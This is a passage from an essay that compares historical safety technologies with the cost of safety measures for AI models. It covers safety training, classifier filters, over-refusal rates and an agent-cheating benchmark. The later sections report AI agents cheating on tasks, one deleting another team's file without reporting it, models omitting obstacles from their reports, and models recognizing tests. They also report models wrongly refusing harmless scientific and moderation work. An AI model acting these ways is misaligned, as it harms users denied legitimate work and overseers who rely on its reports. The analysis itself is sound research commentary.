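The brake is one of several safety technologies that did better than Edison's. This section compares railroad brakes and couplers, matches, refrigerants, car safety equipment and nuclear reactors. Their success depended on how much safer the product was, what it cost, whom the danger threatened, whether buyers could see that danger, and what the law required.

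### Railroad brakes and couplers

On American freight trains of the 1870s, brakemen ran along the roofs of the moving cars and turned a hand brake on each car. To join two cars, a worker stood between them, guided an iron link into a socket as they came together, and dropped in a pin. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died. Coupling accounted for 44 percent of the injuries and deaths.

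Westinghouse's brake let the engineer stop every car from the locomotive. In his improved version, compressed air in a pipe along the whole train held the brakes off, and each car carried its own tank of air. If the pipe broke, its pressure dropped and air from the tanks pushed the brakes on. Railroad officials at first doubted that air could stop a train, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. But by 1880 railroads had installed the automatic brake on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, though no federal law required it.

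Railroads had good commercial reasons to buy better brakes, which allowed longer and faster trains and helped prevent passenger wrecks that killed customers and made headlines. But 7,224 equipped cars is only about three for each locomotive, and American railroads owned hundreds of thousands of freight cars, so most freight trains still relied on brakemen on the roofs.

Freight trains were harder to equip with air brakes, partly because railroads exchanged cars. A company that equipped its own cars often pulled other companies' cars too, and one car without an air pipe cut off the air to every car behind it. Automatic couplers had the same problem because they worked properly only if the next car had a matching one. They also protected only the workers, so a railroad had less to gain from buying them. In 1893 about a quarter of railroad equipment had automatic couplers.

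Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer, spent years campaigning for both devices. American Heritage's *Lorenzo Coffin* describes a trial in which a fifty-car freight train running downhill at forty miles an hour stopped within 500 feet. Coffin then drafted a state law requiring safety equipment, which passed but was ignored by the railroads.

In March 1893 Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act. From January 1898, every interstate train had to have enough power-braked cars for the engineer to control its speed. Every car had to have couplers that locked on contact and that workers could release without stepping between the cars. The railroads' association could choose a standard coupler height, but if it didn't, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, would.

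The fine was only $100 for each violation, but the act changed who paid for injuries. Courts had often ruled that a worker who stayed in a job knowing the equipment was dangerous had accepted the risk. Congress abolished this defense for equipment that broke the new law, so a railroad that saved money by keeping unsafe couplers might have to compensate the workers injured by them.

Railroads had generally opposed safety laws because of the cost, and the commission let them delay full compliance until August 1900. The Federal Railroad Administration explains that after several bad years the railroads could not afford to take older cars out of service. A second act in 1903 required power brakes on half the cars in a train, and the commission raised that share to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910.

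McDonald reprints a trade paper's count of trainmen killed and injured while coupling or uncoupling cars. The last two columns are calculated from it.

| Year | Trainmen | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per 10,000 | Injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 17.3 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 9.1 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
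| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 7.0 | 11.1 |

Between 1893 and 1908 the death rate fell by 59 percent and the injury rate by 77 percent. The law probably didn't cause all of this decline. American Heritage reports that casualties among trainmen dropped 60 percent in the year after the president signed the act, while McDonald's figures for coupling accidents show smaller drops that year, 42 percent for deaths and 37 percent for injuries. The deadline was still years away, and the depression that began in 1893 had reduced traffic. Still, some railroads were presumably preparing for the deadline, and the injury rate fell by almost half between 1900 and 1902, just after the law took full effect.

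### White phosphorus matches

Railroad managers knew that coupling was dangerous, but people who bought matches had little reason to think about how they were made. The popular "strike-anywhere" match contained white phosphorus, whose fumes gave match workers phossy jaw, a disease that rotted the jawbone. A Viennese doctor diagnosed the first case in 1839, and by the mid-1840s there were 22 known cases.

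A safer match had been on sale since the 1850s. It used red phosphorus, which did not cause the disease, but it lit only when struck on a specially prepared surface. In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a London factory that made these matches and sold them as "Lights in Darkest England". The factory also paid about twice the usual wage, according to The Matchgirls Memorial, a group that commemorates an 1888 strike by women at Bryant and May, Britain's best-known match company. Bryant and May bought the factory out after ten years. This is discouraging evidence about whether customers will pay to protect strangers, but the high wages make it hard to know how much the safer phosphorus contributed to the factory's difficulties.

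Chemists then found a substitute with fewer drawbacks. Phosphorus sesquisulfide, a compound of phosphorus and sulfur, could light on almost any rough surface without poisoning the workers. Bryant and May bought the patent rights in 1900, according to *Chronology of the global match industry*. In 1901 the company announced that it would stop using white phosphorus. It did so before Britain's ban took effect in 1910, but it was under pressure. A court had fined it in 1898 over its handling of the disease, and Finland, Denmark, France and Switzerland had already banned white phosphorus.

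Russia taxed white phosphorus matches heavily in 1892 and doubled the rate in 1905. By 1906 they made up only one in fifty of the matches produced there, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. In 1906, seven European countries also signed the Berne Convention, which banned making, importing or selling white phosphorus matches. A country that acted alone risked losing business to foreign factories that still used the poison. The treaty reduced that risk, much as a common deadline meant that a railroad buying couplers no longer had to worry about competitors saving money by not buying them.

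American doctors had assured Alice Hamilton, a pioneer of industrial medicine, that the disease did not exist in the United States because the factories were so clean. In 1908, an investigator named John Andrews showed her evidence of more than 150 cases, according to Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017). If doctors didn't know about these cases, customers are very unlikely to have known.

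The Diamond Match Company held the American patent on the sesquisulfide match. A law against white phosphorus would have made competitors dependent on Diamond, just as Edison's proposed ban would have helped Edison. President Taft publicly asked Diamond to release the patent, and it did in January 1911. In 1912 Congress imposed a tax of two cents per hundred on white phosphorus matches, starting in July 1913. A box of 500 would have carried ten cents in tax, enough to drive it off the market. Congress used a tax because its power to ban a factory process within a state was doubtful.

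*Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits the end of the disease to the tax, the investigations behind it and the availability of a safe alternative. These causes are hard to separate. Cleaner factories would have helped even without a new chemical, and the University of Manchester's *“Match girls” were trailblazers for workers’ rights, argues researcher* (2023) describes the work of Hugh Devlin, a dental researcher who calls the disease entirely preventable. But the safe strike-anywhere match made the law much easier to pass, because nobody had to give up a convenient product.

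### Refrigerants

The dangers of early refrigerators were much closer to the customer. A refrigerator cools by evaporating a liquid inside a sealed circuit, then compressing the gas back into a liquid. In home machines in 1930, that liquid was usually ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of them toxic according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Ammonia and sulfur dioxide at least had a strong smell if they leaked, but methyl chloride could fill a kitchen without anyone noticing.

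In 1923 a Cincinnati dealer advertised methyl chloride as "harmless, odorless and non-poisonous", according to Cincinnati Magazine's *Refrigeration Was A Wonderful Invention When It Wasn’t Trying To Kill You*. Six years later a series of deaths in Chicago caused a panic among refrigerator companies. Even doctors had known little about the gas. Kegel, McNally and Pope (1929) noted in *Methyl Chloride Poisoning from Domestic Refrigerators* that such poisonings had been too rare for textbooks to cover them in much detail.

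General Motors owned Frigidaire, a refrigerator maker that had lost $2.5 million in 1921. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, believed that Frigidaire's future depended on a better refrigerant, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. Thomas Midgley, a chemist who worked for Kettering, found one in three days, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. It was the first of the Freons, a family of nonflammable, nontoxic chemicals. To demonstrate its safety, Midgley inhaled some and blew out a candle with it.

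Freon had few of the drawbacks of Edison's direct current. It cooled well, and a home refrigerator needed so little of it that its price barely affected the cost of the machine. The alternatives put the buyer's own family at risk. Manufacturers switched to it during the 1930s without a national law requiring them to.

Refrigerator sales grew greatly after Freon arrived, but safety explains only part of that growth. American factories built about 5,000 refrigerators in 1921 and hundreds of thousands a year by the end of the decade, mostly with toxic gases, so people were already buying the dangerous machines in large numbers before Freon. By the usual estimates, the share of American homes with a mechanical refrigerator then rose from about 8 percent in 1930 to about 44 percent in 1940. Invention & Technology attributes the early preference for iceboxes to the danger of refrigerators, but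 refrigerators were also bulky and expensive, and their prices fell sharply.

Freon later proved very harmful in a way that nobody had tested for. It is so stable that it drifts intact into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks it apart. The chlorine it releases destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of this in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Buyers had adopted Freon quickly, but they had almost no reason to abandon it, because the damage was spread over the whole world and a family gained nothing by giving up its own.

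Midgley and his colleagues correctly answered the safety question their customers were asking. No test of what the gas did in a kitchen, including inhaling more of it, could have revealed their mistake.

### Ford's safety campaign

Researchers at Cornell University found that being thrown out of a crashing car more than doubled the risk of serious injury, though many Americans in the 1950s thought it was safer than staying inside. Ford also compared 81 cars with seat belts and 81 without, matched for make, weight, speed and type of accident. Belts reduced injuries by about 60 percent, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation.

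Ford's 1956 models came standard with stronger door latches, a recessed steering wheel and a safer mirror. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $16 extra, or $25 with seat belts. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to nearly $22 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety. In one live television demonstration, a crane lifted a car by its seat belts.

Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and by March Ford had moved its advertising back to styling and horsepower. Many in the industry concluded from this that "safety doesn't sell," according to The Henry Ford's museum note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

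The sales figures give little support to that conclusion. The whole industry had a poor year, and Ford did about as well as the rest.

| | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's share of new cars | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| General Motors' share | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Chrysler's share | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Ford's factory sales fell 25.5 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for the whole industry. Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had barely changed its own, so Ford might have expected to lose market share. Some Ford executives thought the company had sold 200,000 more cars because of the campaign.

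Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence, because each buyer had to choose it. Buyers ordered padding in 45 percent of the cars, and about one in seven ordered belts, or 11 percent by another count. Buckle makers had mainly served the aircraft market and had been supplying about 50 a month, but Ford now wanted 1,000 a day. Ford pointed out that only 4 percent of customers had ordered power steering in its first year and 25 percent an automatic transmission. That comparison makes demand for the padding look stronger than it was, since both options cost far more than the padding's $16.

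Ronan concludes that safety does sell. A more cautious reading is that a cheap, well-advertised safety option sold well, while most people still declined the option that would have protected them most. People who bought belts also didn't always use them. Nash, a smaller manufacturer, put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only about 1,000 of them.

General Motors did much to discourage seat belt sales. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee that called belts "not essential for safe driving", a finding Ford and Chrysler refused to endorse. Ronan also repeats an allegation by Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, that General Motors executives pressed Ford to end its safety campaign because talk of crashes would put people off driving. Edison had similarly feared that one customer's death would hurt the whole electrical business.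 Advertising safety also reminds people of the danger, and the market leader has the most to lose if that puts buyers off.

Ronan estimates that a ten-year delay in adopting seat belts led to 200,000 deaths, based on Ford's prediction that belts in every vehicle would halve the 40,000 annual deaths. The estimate assumes that every car would have had belts at once and that everybody would have worn them, so the true figure must be much lower. Federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore them. Wearing them became normal after states made it compulsory. *Safety versus luxury* (Adirondack Daily Enterprise, 2026) reports an insurers' estimate that belts saved more than 450,000 lives between 1968 and 2019.

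Buyers have since become much more interested in safety, at least by their own account. *Consumer survey about vehicle choice* (McCartt and Wells, 2010) reports a national survey of 928 drivers in which 86 percent called safety a very important consideration, ranking it second only to quality and reliability. More than three-quarters had seen safety ratings or information about them. These ratings let buyers compare cars without relying on the manufacturer's word, which Ford's customers couldn't do.

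Car sales sometimes respond quickly to safety ratings. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, published results from a new crash test in August 2012, Volvo dealers reported selling 41 percent more of a top-rated model in the following week than in the week before. One week of sales is weak evidence, and safer cars may also be better in other ways.

Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, use a cleverer method to separate the effect of a rating from the quality of the car. The institute runs eight tests and names its "top safety picks" by rules that change every year, so a car with the same test results can win the award one year and miss it the next. Duong and Scott compare sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019, holding test results constant, so any remaining difference should be the effect of the award. This depends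 on buyers noticing the award and not the separate results behind it.

Duong and Scott also show how buyers who will pay only for their own safety can make the roads more dangerous. Heavy vehicles protect the people inside them but endanger everyone else. Earlier research they cite found that an extra 1,000 pounds in one vehicle raised the risk of death in the other by as much as 46 or 47 percent. The ratings currently ignore weight. Duong and Scott estimate that if the ratings included it, buyers would respond to a 100-pound increase in the average vehicle by choosing cars about seven pounds heavier, and the immediate cost in deaths could reach $215 million.

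### Nuclear reactors

Power companies buy nuclear reactors, but most of the people at risk from an accident are people who live near the reactor. Nearly all power companies have bought light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The main early alternatives either used gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons, or used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

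Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water reactors won through lock-in, largely because the US Navy adopted and developed them early for submarines. The naval program's head, Admiral Hyman Rickover, preferred them to a sodium-cooled design that had proved unreliable in the submarine *Seawolf*. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, his team adapted a naval reactor and had it running at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, less than four years after breaking ground, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*.

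Power companies then ordered reactors before anyone knew what they cost to build and run. The main sellers, General Electric and Westinghouse, had also divided the Niagara contracts in 1893. At first they sold complete plants at a fixed price and lost heavily on them. The low prices persuaded other buyers that nuclear power was cheap. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) finds that competition did not sort good designs from bad ones, because companies had ordered most of the existing plants before the actual costs of the earliest ones were known.

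Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* recounts that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Today light-water reactors make up more than four-fifths of the world's total. The article supports Cowan and criticizes light-water reactors for using fuel inefficiently and for the waste they leave behind, but neither criticism is a claim that a safer reactor lost.

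The evidence that the light-water reactor's rivals were safer is thin. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Report Finds That ‘Advanced’ Nuclear Reactor Designs Are No Better Than Current* (2021) summarizes a review of sodium-cooled, high-temperature gas-cooled and molten-salt reactors, and concludes that they are no better than light-water reactors and in some respects significantly worse. The group has long criticized the nuclear industry, so it had no obvious reason to defend the industry's standard design. But it reviewed designs that companies are developing now, so its conclusion doesn't settle how the gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors of the 1950s compared.

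Accidents don't show which reactor design is safer either, because there have been too few serious ones, at plants run too differently. The reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima were light-water designs, while those at Windscale in England and Chernobyl used graphite. None of these accidents led power companies to switch designs. Nuclear Engineering International expects countries that lose confidence in light water to give up nuclear power rather than buy a different reactor. Buyers may therefore reject even a safer version of an unpopular technology.

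### Why some safety margins decided the outcome

The table compares these cases with the war of the currents. Its entries are judgments, and some leave out a good deal of disagreement.

| Safer option | Safety margin | Extra cost | People at risk | Could buyers see the danger? | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-voltage direct current | Large in the street, small indoors | High at a distance | Mostly line workers | Partly | Removed overhead wires but set no voltage limit | Lost |
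| Air brakes and couplers | Large | High, but brakes allowed longer trains | Mostly train crews | Yes | Required both by 1900 | Won |
| Non-poisonous matches | Nearly total | Small after 1900 | Factory workers | No | Bans and taxes | Won |
| Freon | Large at home, but harmed the ozone layer | Small | Households, later everyone | Only after deaths | None until 1987 | Won, then withdrawn |
| Seat belts, 1956 | Large | About $10 more than padding alone | Buyers and passengers | Poorly | Required from 1968 | Sold modestly, then won |
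| Other reactors | Unclear | Unknown at the time | Workers and neighbors | No | Licensing, which grew up around light water | Lost |

A large safety margin was not enough by itself for the safer technology to win. Non-poisonous matches had about the largest margin of any product here, yet the American tax on poisonous matches came 68 years after the first 22 cases of poisoning were reported. Railroad managers could see how their couplers harmed people, but still waited for a law before switching to safer ones.

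Who was in danger mattered more. The refrigerator industry began switching to Freon within a few years of the Chicago deaths, when the danger was to its customers' families. Match workers and train crews waited decades for protection. They could rarely refuse the work, and the people choosing the equipment were not in danger themselves. The linemen of the 1880s were in much the same position. Seat belts complicate this pattern, because drivers were slow to protect even themselves when they found belts a nuisance and did not expect to crash.

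Price and convenience also mattered, and the safer product spread most easily when it did the same job as the one it replaced. A sesquisulfide match could still be struck on a wall, and a Freon refrigerator still kept milk cold. Other safer products were less convenient. Customers had to carry the right box to light red phosphorus matches, and seat belts took a few seconds to fasten on every trip. Edison's system had a much bigger drawback, because a house five kilometres from the station could not get it at any reasonable price.

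Where the safer product cost more and protected someone other than the buyer, it generally needed a law to win. Laws worked best when a usable substitute already existed and every seller could get it. Congress gave railroads several years to install couplers and let their own association choose the standard height. Diamond released its patent on a nonpoisonous match before Congress taxed the poisonous kind. Edison, by contrast, wanted legislators to require something only low-voltage systems could provide and small towns could not afford. Cities did legislate against one part of the electrical danger, the overhead wires, and any company could buy the remedy.

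Five cases chosen by hand cannot show how often safer technologies win. Most of these are famous because something changed, and safer designs that failed before reaching a customer have left few records. With so few cases and so many differences among them, other explanations would fit nearly as well. Which cases count as victories also depends on the date. In 1960, an observer would have counted couplers, matches and Freon as victories for safety and seat belts as a failure. An observer today would still count couplers and matches, but would replace Freon with seat belts.

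## What do safety measures cost an AI model?

Edison's electricity was safer because he built a different system. Insulation also made electricity safer, but a company could cover its high-voltage wires and go on selling the same current. Most AI safety measures resemble insulation, in that a developer builds an ordinary model, then trains it to refuse dangerous requests or runs a filter alongside it. A developer can also build a model that does less or hold back a model's release, but these measures have different drawbacks for the developer.

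The argument from Edison's defeat works only if the alignment tax is large enough to affect sales. An added safety measure can make the model less capable, make it more expensive to run, or make it refuse harmless requests. These effects need to be measured separately because a developer can often trade one for another. For example, a larger filter makes fewer mistakes but uses more computing power.

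### How training can make a model worse or better

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts them to make the desired text more likely. In safety training the desired text is often a refusal, so the developer trains the model on harmful questions paired with answers that decline to help. The model also uses these parameters for algebra, and adjusting them for one task can make the model worse at another. The examples also teach a style. A model trained on a thousand refusals, each after a line or two of reasoning, may start to reason less about everything.

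Further training can also make a model more useful. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Training it to answer gives users access to knowledge the model already had.

*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a method of safety training, defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in performance that the training causes:

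tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

Here θ₀ stands for the parameters before safety training, θ for the parameters afterwards, and J for the model's performance on reasoning tasks. The tax is zero if the model does at least as well as before. This definition is precise but narrow, since a model could stay just as good at mathematics and still get worse at translation.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired people to compare pairs of answers, then trained the model to produce the kind they preferred. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation from French. But people preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters as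 GPT-3. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training reduced the declines in test scores.

InstructGPT is limited evidence about safety, because it was trained mostly to follow instructions rather than refuse them. But it shows that test scores can fall while the product gets much better for its buyers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found similar losses in other models, in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was to merge the models from before and after the training, but according to the survey, a slight loss remained.

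### The safety tax on reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and science. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of adding safety training afterwards. They mainly tested s1.1-32B, a freely available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

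They trained it five times over on a set of 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. One version of the set, DirectRefusal, gave each refusal the same short piece of thinking, while the other, SafeChain, had long chains of reasoning. They then tested the model on a hard school mathematics competition (AIME24), 500 other mathematics problems (MATH500) and doctorate-level science questions (GPQA). To test safety, they asked it 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers judged harmful.

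| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe by this measure but cut its average score by about half, leaving it worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found no sign of this on theirs.

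Two other reasoning models had more mixed results on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by only one point, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples and their style was already familiar. But it also improved safety less, lowering the harmful score from 50.7 to 42.1. With the other model, LIMO, SafeChain was more a failure than a trade-off, because LIMO lost 8 points and became no safer, its harmful score going from 29.5 to 30.5.

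These figures are a poor guide to commercial models for several reasons. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the 10-point loss with SafeChain amounts to three questions. The harmful questions range widely in seriousness, and one that Huang and colleagues print is a request for a Spanish swear word. Most importantly, the training method was crude. Its final stage used only safety examples, whereas OpenAI had already reduced the loss of ability in its own models in 2022 by mixing in other text. The safety training took ten to fifteen minutes on eight Nvidia chips, so lost ability was almost its only downside.

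Researchers have since looked for gentler methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter chains of reasoning in the safety examples gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, which seems to conflict with DirectRefusal's effect on s1.1-32B. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check. The number of such methods suggests that the tax is real and that its size depends heavily on how a developer trains the model.

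### Filters for requests and answers

A developer can leave the model as it is and screen what goes in and out. The screening is done by classifiers, which are smaller models that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, built such a system to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how it works:

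1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for instance, and buying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model writes example requests and answers for each subject, and software rewords and translates them to add variety.
3. The developers train one classifier on requests and another on answers.
4. When a customer sends a request, the first classifier can block it before the model answers.
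5. While the model writes its answer, the second classifier repeatedly estimates whether the finished text will be harmful, and stops it if the estimate crosses a threshold.

The threshold sets the balance between safety and usefulness. Anthropic set it very cautiously in a prototype and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in detail. Anthropic estimates that about 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found one, though some extracted part of the forbidden information. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made the product impractical to use.

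An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, had much smaller drawbacks. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. It blocked more than 95 percent of a set of automated attacks, while the model alone blocked 14 percent. Much of the improvement came from a longer list of permitted subjects and smaller classifiers.

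The version that added few refusals was therefore not the one that had been thoroughly tested. The people who spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype never attacked its successor. The 0.38-point increase also amounts to only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it applies to one kind of weapon. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the broader list of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. A developer who wants protection against more dangers should expect more wrong refusals.

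Anthropic's next version again reduced both the refusals of ordinary traffic and the extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that works in stages. Checks that need little computing cover all the traffic, and a larger classifier examines only what looks suspicious. One of the lighter checks is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activity. The model produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computing. The best probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. The final system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing of a simpler version that sent everything to one large classifier.

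### From a percentage to a price

Suppose a customer sends a million requests, each with 1,000 tokens of text going in and 500 coming out. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from a company that tests and ranks AI models, gives that model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The customer pays:

- 1 billion input tokens × $8 per million = $8,000
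- 500 million output tokens × $40 per million = $20,000
- total = $28,000

If the $28,000 price did not yet include a filter, adding one with the 2025 overhead of 23.7 percent and charging the customer for all of it would raise the price by about $6,600. The same million requests would cost $7,000 on a model at the median price of $2 and $10, and the filter would add about $1,700. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the 23.7 percent applies only to the cost of running the model, and the price also has to cover research, staff and profit.

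The newer system costs one-fortieth as much as its starting point. Even if that starting point had cost twice as much as the 2025 filter, the overhead would now be about 1.2 percent, or $330 on the $28,000.

A filter's percentage overhead also depends on how expensive the model it protects is to run. The 2025 classifiers protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the same classifiers had protected a model three times as expensive to run, they would have added about 8 percent to its running cost. But more capable models may well need larger classifiers, which would eliminate this saving.

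### Refusing harmless work

At the 2025 rate, the filter would wrongly stop about 3,800 of the million requests, and the developer would lose only about $106 in payment for them. The customers would lose more, because wrongful refusals fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles something dangerous. The filter that stopped fewer than one in 200 ordinary conversations wrongly stopped 26 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, and a chemist who faced that rate every day would look for another model.

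Biologists have had similar trouble with a model's own refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models could screen biological sequences for hazards, which is itself safety work, and reported the share of sequences that each model refused to examine.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
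| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Opus 4.8 refused toxins almost as often as Sonnet 5 did, a difference within the margin of error, but it refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 was therefore worse at telling the two kinds of sequence apart, and most of its wrongful refusals weren't necessary for that level of caution. Haiku 4.5 refused neither kind.

Content moderation is another legitimate job that involves dangerous text. *GMP* (2026) asked models to decide whether posts broke a set of rules. GPT-oss 20B, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download, failed to respond to more than 90 percent of the posts, so a company could not use it for moderation. Most of these failures were empty answers. *GMP* counts them as refusals and attributes them to strong safety training, though an empty answer can also come from a technical fault.

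### Are the safest models weaker?

The safest models on the market are near the top of the latest rankings, though they might be expected to rank low if safety greatly reduced ability. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it.

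OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8 to 19.5 percent. The four models whose parameters anyone can download cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, cheated in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent.

The companies whose agents cheated least also sold the most capable models. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index of ability. In November it ranked Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra second. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Opus 5.5 at 58 and Google's best model at 50. No downloadable model scored above 46.

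This is good evidence that a developer can lead on ability and on one measure of safety at the same time, but it does not show that safety measures leave ability intact. Measuring their effect requires comparing the same model with and without the safety measure, as in the experiment on s1.1-32B, and the rankings compare different models from different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have more money and computing power than most of their competitors, so they could lead even if safety measures made their models substantially less able.

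Some of that tax could also be in the price. Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its highest setting, where it costs four times the median price per token. Each task in the index cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes on average, and no other model that Artificial Analysis compared cost more. Most of this money presumably pays for long reasoning rather than safety. But if safety training makes a model somewhat less capable, its developer can make up for the loss by letting it reason for longer, which raises the customer's bill instead of lowering the model's ranking.

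More capable agents may also cheat less because they can do the task properly and have less reason to fake it, so a low cheating score could partly measure skill. The two rankings also overlap slightly, since one-twentieth of the Artificial Analysis index is based on whether models avoid making things up.

There are also reasons to doubt that the cheating scores measure safety in general. The samples are small, and the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Faisal notes that the models rank differently in another Gray Swan test, which hides hostile instructions in material the agent has to read. Google's newest models were among the strongest in that test. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers another kind of dishonesty. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to fail to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work. Mowshowitz's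 review of the report, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), highlights a finding that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may cheat more in real work.

Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, which makes it a more credible source than either Edison or Westinghouse was.

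### Edison's copper and Anthropic's filter

Most of these costs are small compared with Edison's. By the earlier estimate, his three-wire system cost between 1.3 and 2.5 times as much per lamp as alternating current at one kilometre from the station, and about 17 to 24 times as much at five kilometres. The 2025 filter raised the cost of running a model by 24%, and the newer one by perhaps 1%. Prices already differ much more than this between AI models. Even with the 2025 overhead added, a median-priced model would cost less than a third as much per token as Fable 5.2.

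The copper rule also made Edison's cost disadvantage grow whenever he tried to expand, whereas a filter adds roughly the same percentage to the cost of the millionth request as to the first. Engineers have also made filters much cheaper within a year. Edison's third wire saved copper, but the copper rule still applied.

Lost ability could be a much more serious handicap. A developer whose safety training did as much damage as DirectRefusal did to s1.1-32B would be selling a model half as good as its rival's, and would probably lose as Edison did. The evidence suggests that safety training need not do this much damage. Gentler training lowered the same model's score by 7 points, and the leading commercial models have all had some safety training. Outsiders rarely see a commercial model before that training, so they can't say how many points it loses.

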